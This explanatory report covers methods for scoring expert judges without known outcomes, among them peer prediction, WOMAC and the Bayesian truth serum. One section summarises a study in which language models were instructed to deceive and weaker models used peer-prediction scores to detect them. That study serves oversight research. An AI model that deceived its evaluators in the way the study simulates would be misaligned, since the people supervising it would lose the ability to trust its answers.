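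### Scoring against the most accurate candidates

The funder can make a shared error less likely by giving more weight to people who have been right before. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, propose a method of this kind, whose name stands for "wisdom of the most accurate crowd". Unlike the other methods, it needs some outcomes, so the funder would use it on its old plans. To score a candidate on one plan:

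1. Set aside that candidate's forecasts and that plan's outcome.
2. Rank the other candidates by their accuracy on the remaining plans, and keep roughly the top 5%.
3. Average their forecasts for the plan, and score the candidate against this average.

Suppose a plan has a true chance of success of 5% but succeeds anyway. A candidate who said 6% gets a Brier score of 0.88, and one who said 40% gets 0.36. Lower scores are better, so the worse judge wins. If both are instead scored against the average forecast of the most accurate candidates, and that average is 4%, the first candidate gets 0.0004 and the second gets 0.13.

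Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a less noisy reference answer gives the best forecaster a higher chance of winning. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, honest reporting is an equilibrium in a winner-takes-all contest if the organiser scores forecasts against the true chances. MacKay expects forecasters just behind the leader to be tempted to exaggerate near the end of such a contest, and scoring against the true chances would remove that incentive. But WOMAC only estimates the true chances, and old data can't show whether people would report honestly under it. The proofs also assume that forecasters make independent errors, which isn't true when a field shares a blind spot.

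Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on the 1,683 people who answered all 50 yes-or-no questions in a 2023 contest run by Astral Codex Ten. They repeatedly scored these people on between 5 and 40 of the questions and compared the results with their Brier scores on ten others. WOMAC scores predicted accuracy on those ten better than ordinary Brier scores did. They found the same among 304 people in an IARPA tournament. The result hardly changed when they used only 100 forecasters, about as many as the funder has.

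With 100 candidates, the top 5% is only five people, and a few of them may have been lucky on the old plans. The funder could keep ten or more instead, since the exact share made little difference in the contest data. It could also use their average forecast as the reference answer for new plans. That would be safer than using everyone's average if the new plans don't depend on methods that none of the old ones used.

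### A metaprediction mistaken for a forecast

When people predict what others will say, someone may mistake their predictions for their own beliefs. This happened with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the monthly survey of AI experts. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the closest match to reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected its wording after readers objected.

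The pseudonymous writer titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* why it was a mistake to treat a predicted share of votes as the probability of winning. Suppose one expert is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will choose "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to. Both expect an average share of 23%, but the first gives the rapid scenario no chance of getting the most votes. A commenter on the post adds that even a correct probability would have been only the chance that a scenario fitted best out of the three, not the chance that everything in it would happen.

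Some experts may have misread the question too and given their own probability of rapid progress. Nobody can tell from the answers which experts did this, so the average may combine two different quantities.

The funder can prevent this by putting the forecast and the metaprediction on separate pages, with the forecast first. Before the test, it can ask candidates which number belongs in which box if they believe a plan has a 70% chance of success and expect other graders to average 40%. Anyone who gets it wrong needs the instructions again before their answers count.

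## Use peer prediction to score reports that cannot be checked

A candidate who expects to be scored on closeness to the group has a reason to report what they think the group will say. The funder can weaken this incentive by scoring each report on how well it predicts another judge's report, rather than on whether it matches that report. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) called this the peer-prediction method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, and designed it for product ratings, grant panels and other cases where outcomes don't exist, stay private or arrive too late to be used for rewards.

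### Predicting another judge's report

In an example adapted from theirs, half of all research plans are strong. Judges call a strong plan sound 85% of the time and a weak one sound 45% of the time, and their errors are independent. When one judge finds a plan unsound, there is still a 53.6% chance that a second judge will call it sound. If the funder paid judges for matching, the first judge would earn more on average by saying "sound".

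Under peer prediction, the funder converts each report into a probability that the second judge will say "sound". That probability is 71.2% if the first judge says "sound" and 53.6% if the first judge says "unsound". The funder then scores the probability with a proper scoring rule, using the second judge's report as the outcome. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a first judge who found the plan unsound expects 0.249 from saying so and 0.280 from saying "sound", and so does better by reporting honestly. The funder works out the probabilities, so the judge doesn't have to calculate anything.

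Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no judge gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The funder can also multiply the payments until they compensate judges for reading the plan.

Honesty isn't the only equilibrium, though. If the second judge says "sound" about every plan, the first scores 0.08 by doing the same and about 0.22 by saying "unsound" (lower is better). Honest reporting gives an average score of 0.22, so judges who agree to say "sound" without reading the plans can beat judges who read them and report honestly. Burrell and Schoenebeck cite an experiment in which people were willing and able to coordinate on uninformative reports.

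The method also needs a common prior, meaning that the judges and the funder share the same beliefs about how many plans are strong and how often judges err. Suppose one judge thinks that 90% of plans are strong. After finding a plan unsound, this judge expects a second judge to call it sound with probability 73%. That is closer to the funder's prediction after a "sound" report (71.2%) than after an "unsound" one (53.6%), so the judge expects to score best by falsely reporting "sound". The basic version also assumes that all judges are equally accurate, which leaves out the differences that the funder wants to measure.

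### Comparing agreement across many plans

Later methods replace the common prior with data from many plans. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, describe a version in which a judge gains a point for agreeing with a second judge about the same plan. The judge loses a point if their verdict on that plan matches the second judge's verdict on a different plan. On average,

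score = agreement on the same plan − agreement across different plans.

Suppose two honest judges each mark 80% of plans "sound" and agree on 80% of plans. Their verdicts on different plans would match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

| First judge | Second judge | Same plan | Different plans | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Always "sound" | Honest | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
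| "Sound" at random, 80% of the time | Honest | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Always "sound" | Always "sound" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Plain agreement gives the first two rows the same score, and it gives the highest score to the pair who never read anything. Subtracting agreement across different plans fixes both problems. The resulting 0.12 is also the numerator of Cohen's kappa, which here is 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. Judges could still all agree to swap the words "sound" and "unsound", but they would score the same 0.12 as they would by being honest, so they have no reason to prefer swapping.

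This score can measure skill if the plans are all of a similar kind and the judges' errors are independent. Let f be the share of plans that will succeed. Let d be how much more often a judge says "sound" about plans that will succeed than about plans that will fail. The expected score is then

2f(1 − f) × d of the candidate × d of the other judge.

If half the plans will succeed and the other judges have a d of 0.5, a candidate with a d of 0.6 scores 0.15 and a candidate with a d of 0.3 scores 0.075. The funder can rank the two candidates correctly without knowing which plans will succeed. Omar, who ranked plans backwards, would get a negative score.

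*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) proves that, given enough judges and plans, three many-task methods rank judges by how informative their reports are. But two of them reward any statistical relation, including a negative one, so Omar would score as well as Mina, who ranked the plans correctly.

### Whether the scores rank skill in practice

Peer prediction was designed to reward honesty and effort. Its payments can do that on average and still be a poor measure of any one person. Burrell and Schoenebeck use the term "measurement integrity" for how well the payments measure the quality of people's reports. They point out that a student who earned a B would not accept an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F instead.

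Researchers simulated courses in which 500 students each graded four classmates' work per assignment, on a scale from 0 to 10. They compared each student's reward with how accurately that student graded. A simple score for closeness to the average of the four grades tracked accuracy very well, and most peer-prediction scores did worse. Data from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University were noisier but consistent with these results.

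Both tests favoured closeness to the average. The simulated students shared no biases, so their errors tended to cancel out. In the real course, some of the "true" grades came from an algorithm that took classmates' grades into account. Neither test shows what would happen if a whole class made the same mistake.

Simulated students could also game the closeness score by moving each grade halfway towards the average they expected for the course. One peer-prediction method, which used a statistical model of each grader's bias and reliability, gave essentially no advantage to any of the dishonest strategies that Burrell and Schoenebeck tried. Peer prediction is therefore more useful if candidates know how the funder will score them.

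Wang and colleagues tested whether peer scores could identify good forecasters in 14 sets of human forecasts. They ranked people by peer score, without using any outcomes. For each question, they averaged the forecasts of the top 10% or the top ten people, whichever was more. The table gives Brier scores for the many-task method described above, converted to a 0-to-1 scale.

| Source | Datasets | People in each | Everyone's average forecast | Selected people's average forecast |
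|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project | 4 | 948 to 3,086 | 0.081 | 0.043 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 3 | 87 to 551 | 0.090 | 0.087 |
| MIT studies | 7 | 20 to 51 | 0.205 | 0.164 |
| All | 14 | 20 to 3,086 | 0.145 | 0.113 |

Keeping only the people with the top peer scores reduced the average error by 22%. The improvement was statistically significant in eight datasets, but in one the selected group did significantly worse than everyone together. Weighting people by their peer scores instead worked about equally well. The gain was smallest in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, where people made only about 28 to 37 forecasts each. Wang and colleagues suspect this was too few to estimate anyone's skill.

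The scores also identified accurate individuals better than chance. When Wang and colleagues listed the top 30% of people under each of five peer scores, roughly half of the people appeared on all five lists. About 60% of those people were among the most accurate 30%.

Two features of the study make it less encouraging for the funder. First, the peer scores and the accuracy figures came from the same questions, which can exaggerate how well they match, as it can with consensus scores. Second, the majority was usually right even without selection. In the Good Judgment Project data, which consisted of each person's last forecast on a question, the majority was right at least 90% of the time. Results were mixed in the MIT data, which Wang and colleagues say covered topics such as state capitals, art prices and skin lesions. Selection improved the score from 0.23 to 0.17 in a dataset where the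 majority was right 58% of the time, but worsened it from 0.24 to 0.27 in one where the majority was right 62% of the time.

The five peer scores also performed about equally well, although two of them were the proxy and surrogate scores from the previous section. When candidates report honestly, neither study gives the funder a strong reason to replace a simple consensus score with a more complicated one.

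### Judges who agree for the wrong reason

If judges all react to the same superficial feature, their errors are not independent. Burrell and Schoenebeck describe this as a problem of "cheap" signals, which take less effort to observe than the quality of the work. For example, students might grade by counting typos or reading only the introduction.

Suppose half the plans are long, half will succeed, and length is unrelated to success. Careful readers have a d of 0.5. Other candidates mark long plans "sound" and short ones "unsound".

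| Pair of judges | Same plan | Different plans | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful readers | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Two who go by length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One of each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

If a share s of the other candidates judge plans by length, a careful reader averages 0.125 × (1 − s) and someone who judges by length averages 0.5 × s. The two averages are equal when s is 20%, and above that, candidates who judge by length outscore careful readers. As with consensus scores, using more plans doesn't help.

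A verdict from a popular AI model also takes little effort to get. Candidates who paste each plan into the same model will agree almost perfectly, whether or not the model is right. Wang and colleagues advise caution with peer scores when forecasters discuss the questions beforehand or are machines trained on similar data with similar methods.

The funder can remove the advantage of judging by length by comparing verdicts only across plans of similar length. Among long plans, people who go by length say "sound" every time, so they agree as often across different plans as on the same plan and score zero. Careful readers still score 0.125. But this works only for features the funder has thought of and can measure. Fluency is harder to measure than length, and a funder that tries to match plans on several features will soon run out of similar plans.

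It can also test for the problem by padding some plans without changing their content and giving each candidate a random mix of padded and original plans. Candidates who mark the padded ones "sound" more often are probably reacting to length.

Checking some reports against known answers may work better alone than combined with peer prediction. Burrell and Schoenebeck cite a theoretical study of peer grading in which teaching assistants checked some of the grades. Adding peer prediction increased the number of checks needed to make honest grading worthwhile. One likely reason is that the checks then have to outweigh what graders can gain by agreeing on a signal that takes little effort to observe. A funder with enough known answers to keep peer scoring honest should consider scoring candidates on those answers alone.

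### Candidates who want a post

The guarantees so far concern a judge's average score, but a candidate who needs to pass a cutoff may prefer to gamble. Zhang and colleagues show this with the "peer truth serum", a method that gives a higher score for agreeing on rare answers. If judges mark 80% of plans "sound", agreeing on "sound" scores 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 and agreeing on "unsound" scores 1 / 0.2 = 5. With the two honest judges from the earlier example, an honest candidate agrees on "sound" for 70% of plans and on "unsound" for 10%, for an average of 1.375. A candidate who always says "unsound" averages only 1.0 but has a 20% chance of scoring 5 on any given plan, twice the honest candidate's chance, so lying is the better strategy if only a 5 will win the post.

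Zhang and colleagues look for scoring methods under which honesty is at least as likely as any other strategy to reach a cutoff, wherever the cutoff is set. They call this property stochastic dominance. One way to achieve it is to convert each score into a chance of winning a single prize, but the lottery adds so much luck that the result is a poor measure of skill. Dividing the questions into groups and holding a lottery for each group recovers some of the lost precision.

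Their own method, for questions with two possible answers, sets how often each answer should appear. If a judge says "sound" too often, the funder changes randomly chosen "sound" verdicts to "unsound" until the totals match, then counts agreements, so judges no longer gain by overusing the common answer. In most of their simulations, this method's scores responded more strongly to effort, relative to random variation, than those of any other method with the same guarantee.

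The guarantee covers a candidate's own score, but the funder compares candidates. A candidate whose reports affect a rival's score could gain by lowering that score. The funder can avoid this by scoring all candidates against judges who aren't applying.

Another solution is to ask judges for rankings instead of verdicts. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) have judges rank the same items and score them by how many pairs they put in the same order. Ranking four plans involves six pairwise comparisons, so two judges who differ on one pair agree on five of the six. Simple agreement works here because a comparison has no common answer to fall back on. Although most plans may be sound, either plan in a pair is equally likely to be the better one before anyone reads them. A judge who finds plan A better than plan B should therefore expect another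 judge to be more likely to agree than disagree.

Chen and colleagues prove that honest rankings have the stochastic dominance property, even if judges differ in accuracy. Their proof requires that the plans look alike in advance and that each judge is more likely than not to put two plans in the right order. A plan from a famous laboratory would break the first condition, so the funder should remove names. The funder should also shuffle the list for each judge, because judges could otherwise agree to rank plans in the order they appear. Even with both precautions, judges could still rank plans by length.

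Chen and colleagues' method was more sensitive to the quality of reports than the other methods they compared, both in simulations and in a dataset of people's sushi preferences. But preferences have no right answers, so the sushi data can't show that the scores identify accurate judges.

### Scoring a judge by repetition

If the judge is an AI system, the funder can run it several times on the same plan and doesn't need a second judge. Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, proposes a score based on this idea:

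1. Run the judge twice on the same plan. If the verdicts differ, the score is −1 and the test ends.
2. If they match, run the judge on other randomly chosen plans until it gives that verdict again.
3. The score is the number of other plans this took, minus 1.

A judge that always says "sound" matches itself immediately and scores 0. A judge that tosses a coin also averages 0, because it scores −1 half the time and an average of 1 the other half. A perfectly consistent judge that calls half the plans sound averages 1. If that judge departs from its usual verdict 10% of the time, its average falls to 0.64.

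Robertson proves that the average measures how much information the verdicts carry about which plan the judge read, not about whether the plan will succeed. A judge that goes purely by length would score a perfect 1, as would a consistent judge that gets every plan backwards. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index has the same weakness. The method also requires independent repetitions, which are easy to get from a model with no memory of earlier runs but hard from a person who remembers the plan.

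### Weak predictors and strong language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to score answers from language models that were much larger than the model supervising them. Several models answer a question. A small model then estimates the probability of one model's answer, first without seeing any other answer and then after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is

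log(probability after reading its answer) − log(probability before).

If the second model's answer raises the probability from 20% to 60%, it scores log(0.6 / 0.2) = 1.10. If it lowers the probability to 10%, it scores −0.69. Neither calculation requires the small model to decide which answer is correct.

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, medicine and law. They told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive, then checked how well the scores separated the two groups. When small models graded the answers directly, they did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction separated honest from deceptive answers better as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the deceptive models were over 100 times larger than the predictor.

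The scores also worked as a training signal. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer scores, using a predictor with only 135 million parameters. The model regained most of its lost accuracy and did better than when they trained it on direct grades from a model with 7 billion parameters.

The study gives only limited support for the idea that people who can't evaluate a research plan could use the same method to identify good human judges. The small models didn't judge the answers, and the scores went to the models that answered. In the human equivalent, a research assistant would predict one expert's review of a plan before and after reading another expert's review, and the experts would receive the scores.

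Honest copies of one model tend to give similar answers, so a deceptive copy stands out. Honest human experts can disagree as widely as the psychiatrists who rated mental-health advice, and a score based on mutual prediction could penalise the one who is right. Copies of a model can also share a false belief, which this method would reward as readily as a true one. The experiment mainly tested whether the scores could detect lying, but the funder mostly needs to tell which honest judges are right.

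The evidence is limited even for detecting lies. The deceptive models had at most 27 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models of 2026. They were also following an instruction to deceive, not planning together, and the study's theorems don't cover collusion.

The funder can test the human version on old plans. It could ask an assistant with no training in the field to predict experts' reviews. The funder would then calculate the experts' scores and check whether the highest scorers were also the most accurate about which plans succeeded. Repeating the test with a more knowledgeable assistant would show whether a wider gap in expertise helps with people too.

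## Use the Bayesian truth serum to find informed minorities

A candidate who spots a flaw that most others miss will disagree with nearly everyone, so consensus scores and peer prediction may both rank that candidate near the bottom. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposed a score that can rank such a person near the top. The Bayesian truth serum asks each person to give an answer and to predict how many people will give each answer (a metaprediction). It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

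### The two parts of the score

Suppose 100 candidates each say whether a plan is sound or flawed. On average they predict that 15% will say "flawed", but 30% do. Each candidate's score has two parts, and higher is better. The first part is the information score:

ln(share of people who gave the candidate's answer / average predicted share for that answer).

Saying "flawed" earns ln(0.30 / 0.15) = ln 2, or about 0.69. Saying "sound" earns ln(0.70 / 0.85), or about −0.19. The majority's answer scores worse because people expected it to be even more popular.

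The second part is the prediction score, which depends on the candidate's own metaprediction:

Σ x ln(y/x),

where x is the share of people who gave an answer, y is the share the candidate predicted, and the sum runs over the possible answers. A perfect prediction scores 0 and any other scores less.

| Candidate | Answer | Predicted share saying "flawed" | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
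|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | Flawed | 20% | 0.69 | −0.03 | 0.66 |
| Greta | Sound | 30% | −0.19 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Felix | Sound | 8% | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.40 |

The first part averages the predictions with a geometric mean, which a single prediction near 0% can pull down sharply. A prediction of 0% for an answer that somebody gives makes the score infinitely bad, so the funder should accept only predictions from 1% to 99%.

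### Why honest answers score best

Nadia has found a flaw in the plan. If it is real, some of the other candidates have probably noticed it too, so she expects "flawed" to be a more common answer than people who missed the flaw expect. Their low predictions bring down the average, so she expects the average prediction for "flawed" to be too low. A candidate who finds the plan sound can reason the same way about "sound". Both do best by answering honestly, even if one of them expects to be in the minority.

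*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example that we can apply to plans. Suppose 70% of plans are strong, and judges call 80% of strong plans and 10% of weak ones sound. A judge who finds a plan sound expects 76% of the others to agree, while a judge who finds it flawed expects 34% to call it sound. In a very large group, the first judge expects an information score of 0.13 for saying "sound" and −0.33 for "flawed". The second expects 0.14 for saying "flawed" and −0.79 for "sound".

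The proof assumes that everyone else answers honestly and that every judge cares only about the score. As in the original peer-prediction method, the judges must share a common prior, but here the funder doesn't have to know it, because the metapredictions reveal it. The group must be large. Each judge's impression must also depend only on the plan's true quality and on errors that are independent of everyone else's. The errors aren't independent if the judges all react to a plan's length.

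The funder can partly check the assumption of a common prior, because if it holds, everyone who gives the same answer should also make the same metaprediction. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) found no study that reported this check, and notes that people in published datasets often start from very different beliefs.

### A version for three or more people

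The original score can reward lying in a small group. With the same beliefs but only three judges, a judge who finds a plan sound expects a total score of −0.45 for saying so and 0.30 for saying "flawed". This happens because the small-group formula pulls the observed shares towards the middle to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the expected answer look less popular than people predicted.

Witkowski and Parkes designed a robust version that works for three or more people, as long as there are only two possible answers. To score one judge:

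1. Take a second judge's prediction of how many people will say "sound".
2. Raise it if the first judge said "sound" and lower it if the first judge said "flawed". The size of the change is the distance from the prediction to 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer.
3. Score the result against a third judge's answer, using the Brier score.
4. Score the first judge's own prediction against the third judge's answer in the same way, and add the two scores.

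The first judge's answer changes a prediction of 34% by the second judge to either 68% or 0%, and a prediction of 76% to either 100% or 53%. In the example, a judge who finds the plan sound expects a better Brier score from step 3 by saying so than by lying (0.21 versus 0.34, where lower is better).

The robust version of the Bayesian truth serum would suit the funder's final panel of 12 better than its 100 candidates. It encourages honesty, but each score depends on just two other people, so a judge's score on one plan is very weak evidence of skill.

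### The surprisingly popular answer

The same idea can be used to choose between answers. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose picking whichever answer is more popular than people predicted. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. Prelec's slides *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research* (2019) give the figures for this question and a similar one about South Carolina.

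| Question | Said yes | Predicted to say yes | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | 67% | 77% | No (correct) |
| Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? | 64% | 59% | Yes (correct) |

People who thought Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania expected almost everyone to agree. Those who knew it was Harrisburg expected to be in the minority, because they could see why others would get it wrong.

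Prelec and colleagues explain the rule with a biased coin. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if the right answer were no, and 90% would say yes if it were yes. People know these figures but not which case they are in, so their predictions of the yes share fall between 60% and 90%. If the right answer is no, the actual share is 60%, lower than people predicted. Most people say yes in both cases, so a majority vote would choose yes even when the right answer is no.

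With more than two options, several answers can be more popular than predicted, so the rule needs a more complicated formula. Even with two options, the rule finds only the answer that best fits the evidence people have. There was no informed minority to find in the earlier example, where all 12 experts accepted a mistaken account of DNA replication.

### Why confidence can't replace metapredictions

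Prelec and colleagues construct two cases in which a simpler method, asking candidates how confident they are and giving more weight to the confident ones, must fail even if everyone reasons perfectly. The table applies their numbers to two plans.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Say "sound" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say "sound" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say "flawed" | 83% | 83% |
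| Average prediction of how many will say "sound" | 81% | 42% |
| Truth | Flawed | Sound |

The votes and confidence levels are identical, so any method that uses only these must give both plans the same verdict and get one wrong. The plans differ in what people believed before they looked. Plan A comes from a group in which 58% of plans are sound, and nearly everyone approves the sound ones, so two-thirds approval is a bad sign. The same level of approval is a good sign for Plan B, because only a third of the plans in its group are sound and people rarely approve the bad ones. The metapredictions show this difference. Prelec and colleagues also prove in general that votes and confidence levels are always compatible with any answer being right.

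### How well the rule worked

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no judgements about state capitals, general knowledge, whether skin lesions were malignant, and whether artworks were worth more than $30,000. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 judgements for which they also measured confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than picking the answer whose supporters were most confident, although that difference was not statistically significant.

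The gain depended heavily on the topic. The rule made 48% fewer errors than a majority vote on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. The rule can seldom overturn a majority if people expect a close vote. In the general-knowledge study, people predicted a split between 40% and 60% on 81% of the questions, compared with 22% in the other studies.

The art study is the closest to the funder's problem. Most of the professionals managed galleries and knew that expensive works are rare, so when they were unsure about a work, they guessed that it was cheap. An average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000. A majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time, because majority voting counted their shared knowledge repeatedly. The surprisingly popular rule needed only about 25% of the votes to call a work expensive, which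 removed the bias. Research reviewers who all know that ambitious plans usually fail could similarly outvote the few who see why a particular one will succeed.

Later results are mixed. According to Lehmann, *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (Wilkening, Martinie and Howe, 2022) confirmed the original results but found no significant advantage over majority or confidence-weighted voting in its own study. In three other studies, the rule did little better than simpler methods, but participants barely beat chance, so there may have been no informed minority to find. Lehmann also objects that Prelec and colleagues compared their rule with simple votes instead of the best existing ways of combining forecasts.

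### From picking answers to ranking people

Prelec proves that when everyone answers honestly, a person's total truth-serum score equals the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual distribution of opinions, plus a constant that is the same for everyone. If that distribution is enough to reveal the truth, the scores rank the funder's candidate judges by how much probability they gave to the truth.

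The earlier example, in which 70% of plans are strong, shows how this works in a very large group.

| Plan | Judge's answer | Probability the judge gives to the truth | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Sound | 95% | 0.20 |
| Strong | Flawed | 34% | −0.82 |
| Weak | Sound | 5% | −2.31 |
| Weak | Flawed | 66% | 0.26 |

For the strong plan, the two scores differ by 1.02, which is, apart from rounding, the difference between the logarithms of 95% and 34%. The funder can calculate the scores without knowing whether the plan is strong.

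*Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) shows that a whole class of scoring methods produces this ranking. If a method makes honesty the best policy and its results depend only on the probabilities people give to the true state, it must rank people by those probabilities. Under some further mathematical conditions, the score must also be logarithmic. This extends an older result about forecasts with known outcomes, where the logarithmic score is the only proper rule that depends only on the probability given to what happened.

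In the theory, everyone who gives the same answer also makes the same metaprediction, so they all get the same score. If an expert and a lucky guesser both call a plan flawed, the funder can't tell them apart until they have judged many plans. The "true state" in these results is a state of opinion, so if a whole field shares a mistake, people can predict the distribution of opinions perfectly and still be wrong about the plans.

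Prelec's slides include evidence from a US election survey whose first wave had 4,511 respondents. People stated how likely they were to vote for each party and later reported what they had done. The stated probabilities were poorly calibrated among the fifth with the lowest truth-serum scores. This suggests that low scores can identify unreliable answers, but predicting one's own vote is very different from predicting whether a research plan will work.

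### The gap between forecast and metaprediction

*Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd when past performance is unknown* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) proposes a simpler sign of expertise. Each person gives a probability and predicts the group's average probability. The method then weights each person by the gap between the two. If everyone starts from the same beliefs, a large gap means that a person has seen something that changed their mind.

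In the earlier example, Idris correctly gave a plan a 70% chance of success and expected the others to average 42%, a gap of 28 points. If Vera, who gave it 45%, expected the same average, her gap is 3 points. Idris therefore gets about nine times as much weight, and their combined forecast is 68% instead of the unweighted average of 57.5%.

But the method rewards anyone who knowingly disagrees with the group, including people who are wrong. Suppose a third candidate, Oskar, misreads the plan and gives it 5%, but also expects an average of 42%. His gap of 37 points gives him more weight than Idris. The weighted forecast of all three is 34%, which is worse than their simple average of 40%.

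Martinie and colleagues tested the method on 500 true-or-false science statements from US school material. Each of 459 online workers judged 100 of them. After the researchers adjusted both combined forecasts away from 50%, the weighted forecast had a Brier score 0.062 better than the simple average. The advantage was about 0.09 on the hardest statements, with no significant difference on the easiest, where nearly everyone probably knew the answer. The method also gave no significant improvement on college basketball forecasts, where the forecasters didn't seem to include any experts.

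These results suggest that people with large gaps knew more on average. But the results concern the combined forecast, so they don't show that the funder could identify particular experts by their gaps. *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy* (Zhang, Jahani and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how accurate the metapredictions are, the approach covered earlier under consensus scoring.

### Agreeing without finding the truth

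The economist Robin Hanson argues in his Overcoming Bias post *Surprising Popularity* that these methods work only if finding the truth is the easiest way for people to coordinate their answers. Someone taking a one-off survey about state capitals without contact with other participants may do best by working out the right answer. But people who can talk can agree on an answer in advance. Even without talking, someone who knows from an obscure legal history that the usual records name the wrong capital has reason to give the answer in those records.

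This last point doesn't contradict Prelec's proof that honesty improves the expected score even of people in the minority, because the proof assumes that holding an opinion is evidence that others hold it too. A person who is sure that nobody else has read the legal history has no such evidence, and so no reason to expect their answer to be more common than predicted.

Truth-serum scores always average zero across the group, so the candidates can't all gain by colluding on an answer, but some can still gain at the others' expense. Suppose a plan is sound, but 20 of the 100 candidates agree to call it flawed and correctly predict that 20% will say so. The other 80 say "sound" and predict that 5% will say "flawed". Each of the 20 scores 1.11, and each honest candidate scores −0.28. Twenty candidates who consulted the same mistaken AI model could get the same advantage without colluding.

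To make coordination harder, Hanson suggests questioning random people at random times in isolated rooms, phrasing the questions in unusual ways, and preferring people who learned about the topic by different routes. The funder can do most of this in its supervised sessions. Hanson still expects the method to be most useful for producing standard answers that people can repeat without looking foolish, and would use something closer to a prediction market to find unpopular truths.

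### When people misjudge one another

A reader of Hanson's post raises the question "Does homeopathy cure cancer?" Believers know that most people disagree with them, but most people may not know how many believers there are. If 10% of people say yes, and people predict on average that 5% will, the surprisingly popular answer is yes. The rule can't distinguish an informed minority from a fringe that is larger than people expect.

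The rule can also fail when experts overestimate how many others will agree with them. Suppose 30% of candidates are experts who notice a real flaw in a plan, and the other 70% predict that only 20% will call the plan flawed. If the experts think the flaw is obvious and predict 60%, the average prediction is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%. Only 30% answer "flawed", which is less than predicted, so the rule picks the wrong answer. If the experts had correctly predicted 30%, the average would have been 23% and the rule would have worked.

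Prelec and colleagues reply that the rule tolerates some errors in people's predictions. It still works if people consider only the answer they think is right when predicting the vote. People who find the task too hard and predict an even split only move the result towards the majority's answer. But neither point applies to experts who systematically overestimate everyone else. The funder can reduce this problem by asking candidates to predict only the answers of other candidates, who have passed the same screening. It can also let them practise on a few plans and see how the group voted.

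### Candidates who don't understand the score

Few people could work out from the formula why truthful answers earn the most. Prelec suggested that researchers can simply assure people that they do, without explaining why. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works. In one experiment, people who had to donate real money gave 44% of their earnings. People answering hypothetically said they would give 77%, but this fell to 47% among those who received the assurance. In another study, 40% of people voted for a donation when the vote was real and 81% when it was hypothetical. The assurance reduced the hypothetical figure only to 66%.

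Lehmann points out that these studies test whether people believe the promise that honest answers score best, not whether the score works. An organiser could make the same promise and pay at random. The promise may also be false, because it holds only if the method's assumptions are met and everyone else is honest. In a survey of energy experts, predicting that the price of oil in Australia would rise by 11% to 25% earned a high score, and so did predicting a rise of at least 51%. Predicting a rise of 26% to 50% earned a negative score. It makes little sense for a forecast between two good ones to be bad, so the assumptions probably failed.

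A little evidence suggests that seeing their scores can by itself change how people behave. In one experiment, participants saw their scores after each question but were not told that honesty would be rewarded. They claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on.

Simpler methods may be easier to explain, such as peer betting, in which people bet on what others will answer. In one experiment, participants received a full explanation of the rewards and could do extra work to learn more before choosing between two boxes. Those who bet on their peers' answers did more of this work than those with no incentive, but less than those who bet on the right answer. In another study, a closely related method made no difference to truthfulness.

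### What the funder can use now

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for getting honest answers without an answer key and concluded that the evidence is too thin to recommend using any of them yet in science, policy or business. Lehmann argues that the methods should be compared with simply asking people, which usually works well. In one experiment, participants who received a fixed payment were more truthful than those paid through peer prediction. Many studies also paid a bonus only to the top scorers, which changes the incentives. A funder that appoints only the top 12 scorers changes them in the same way.

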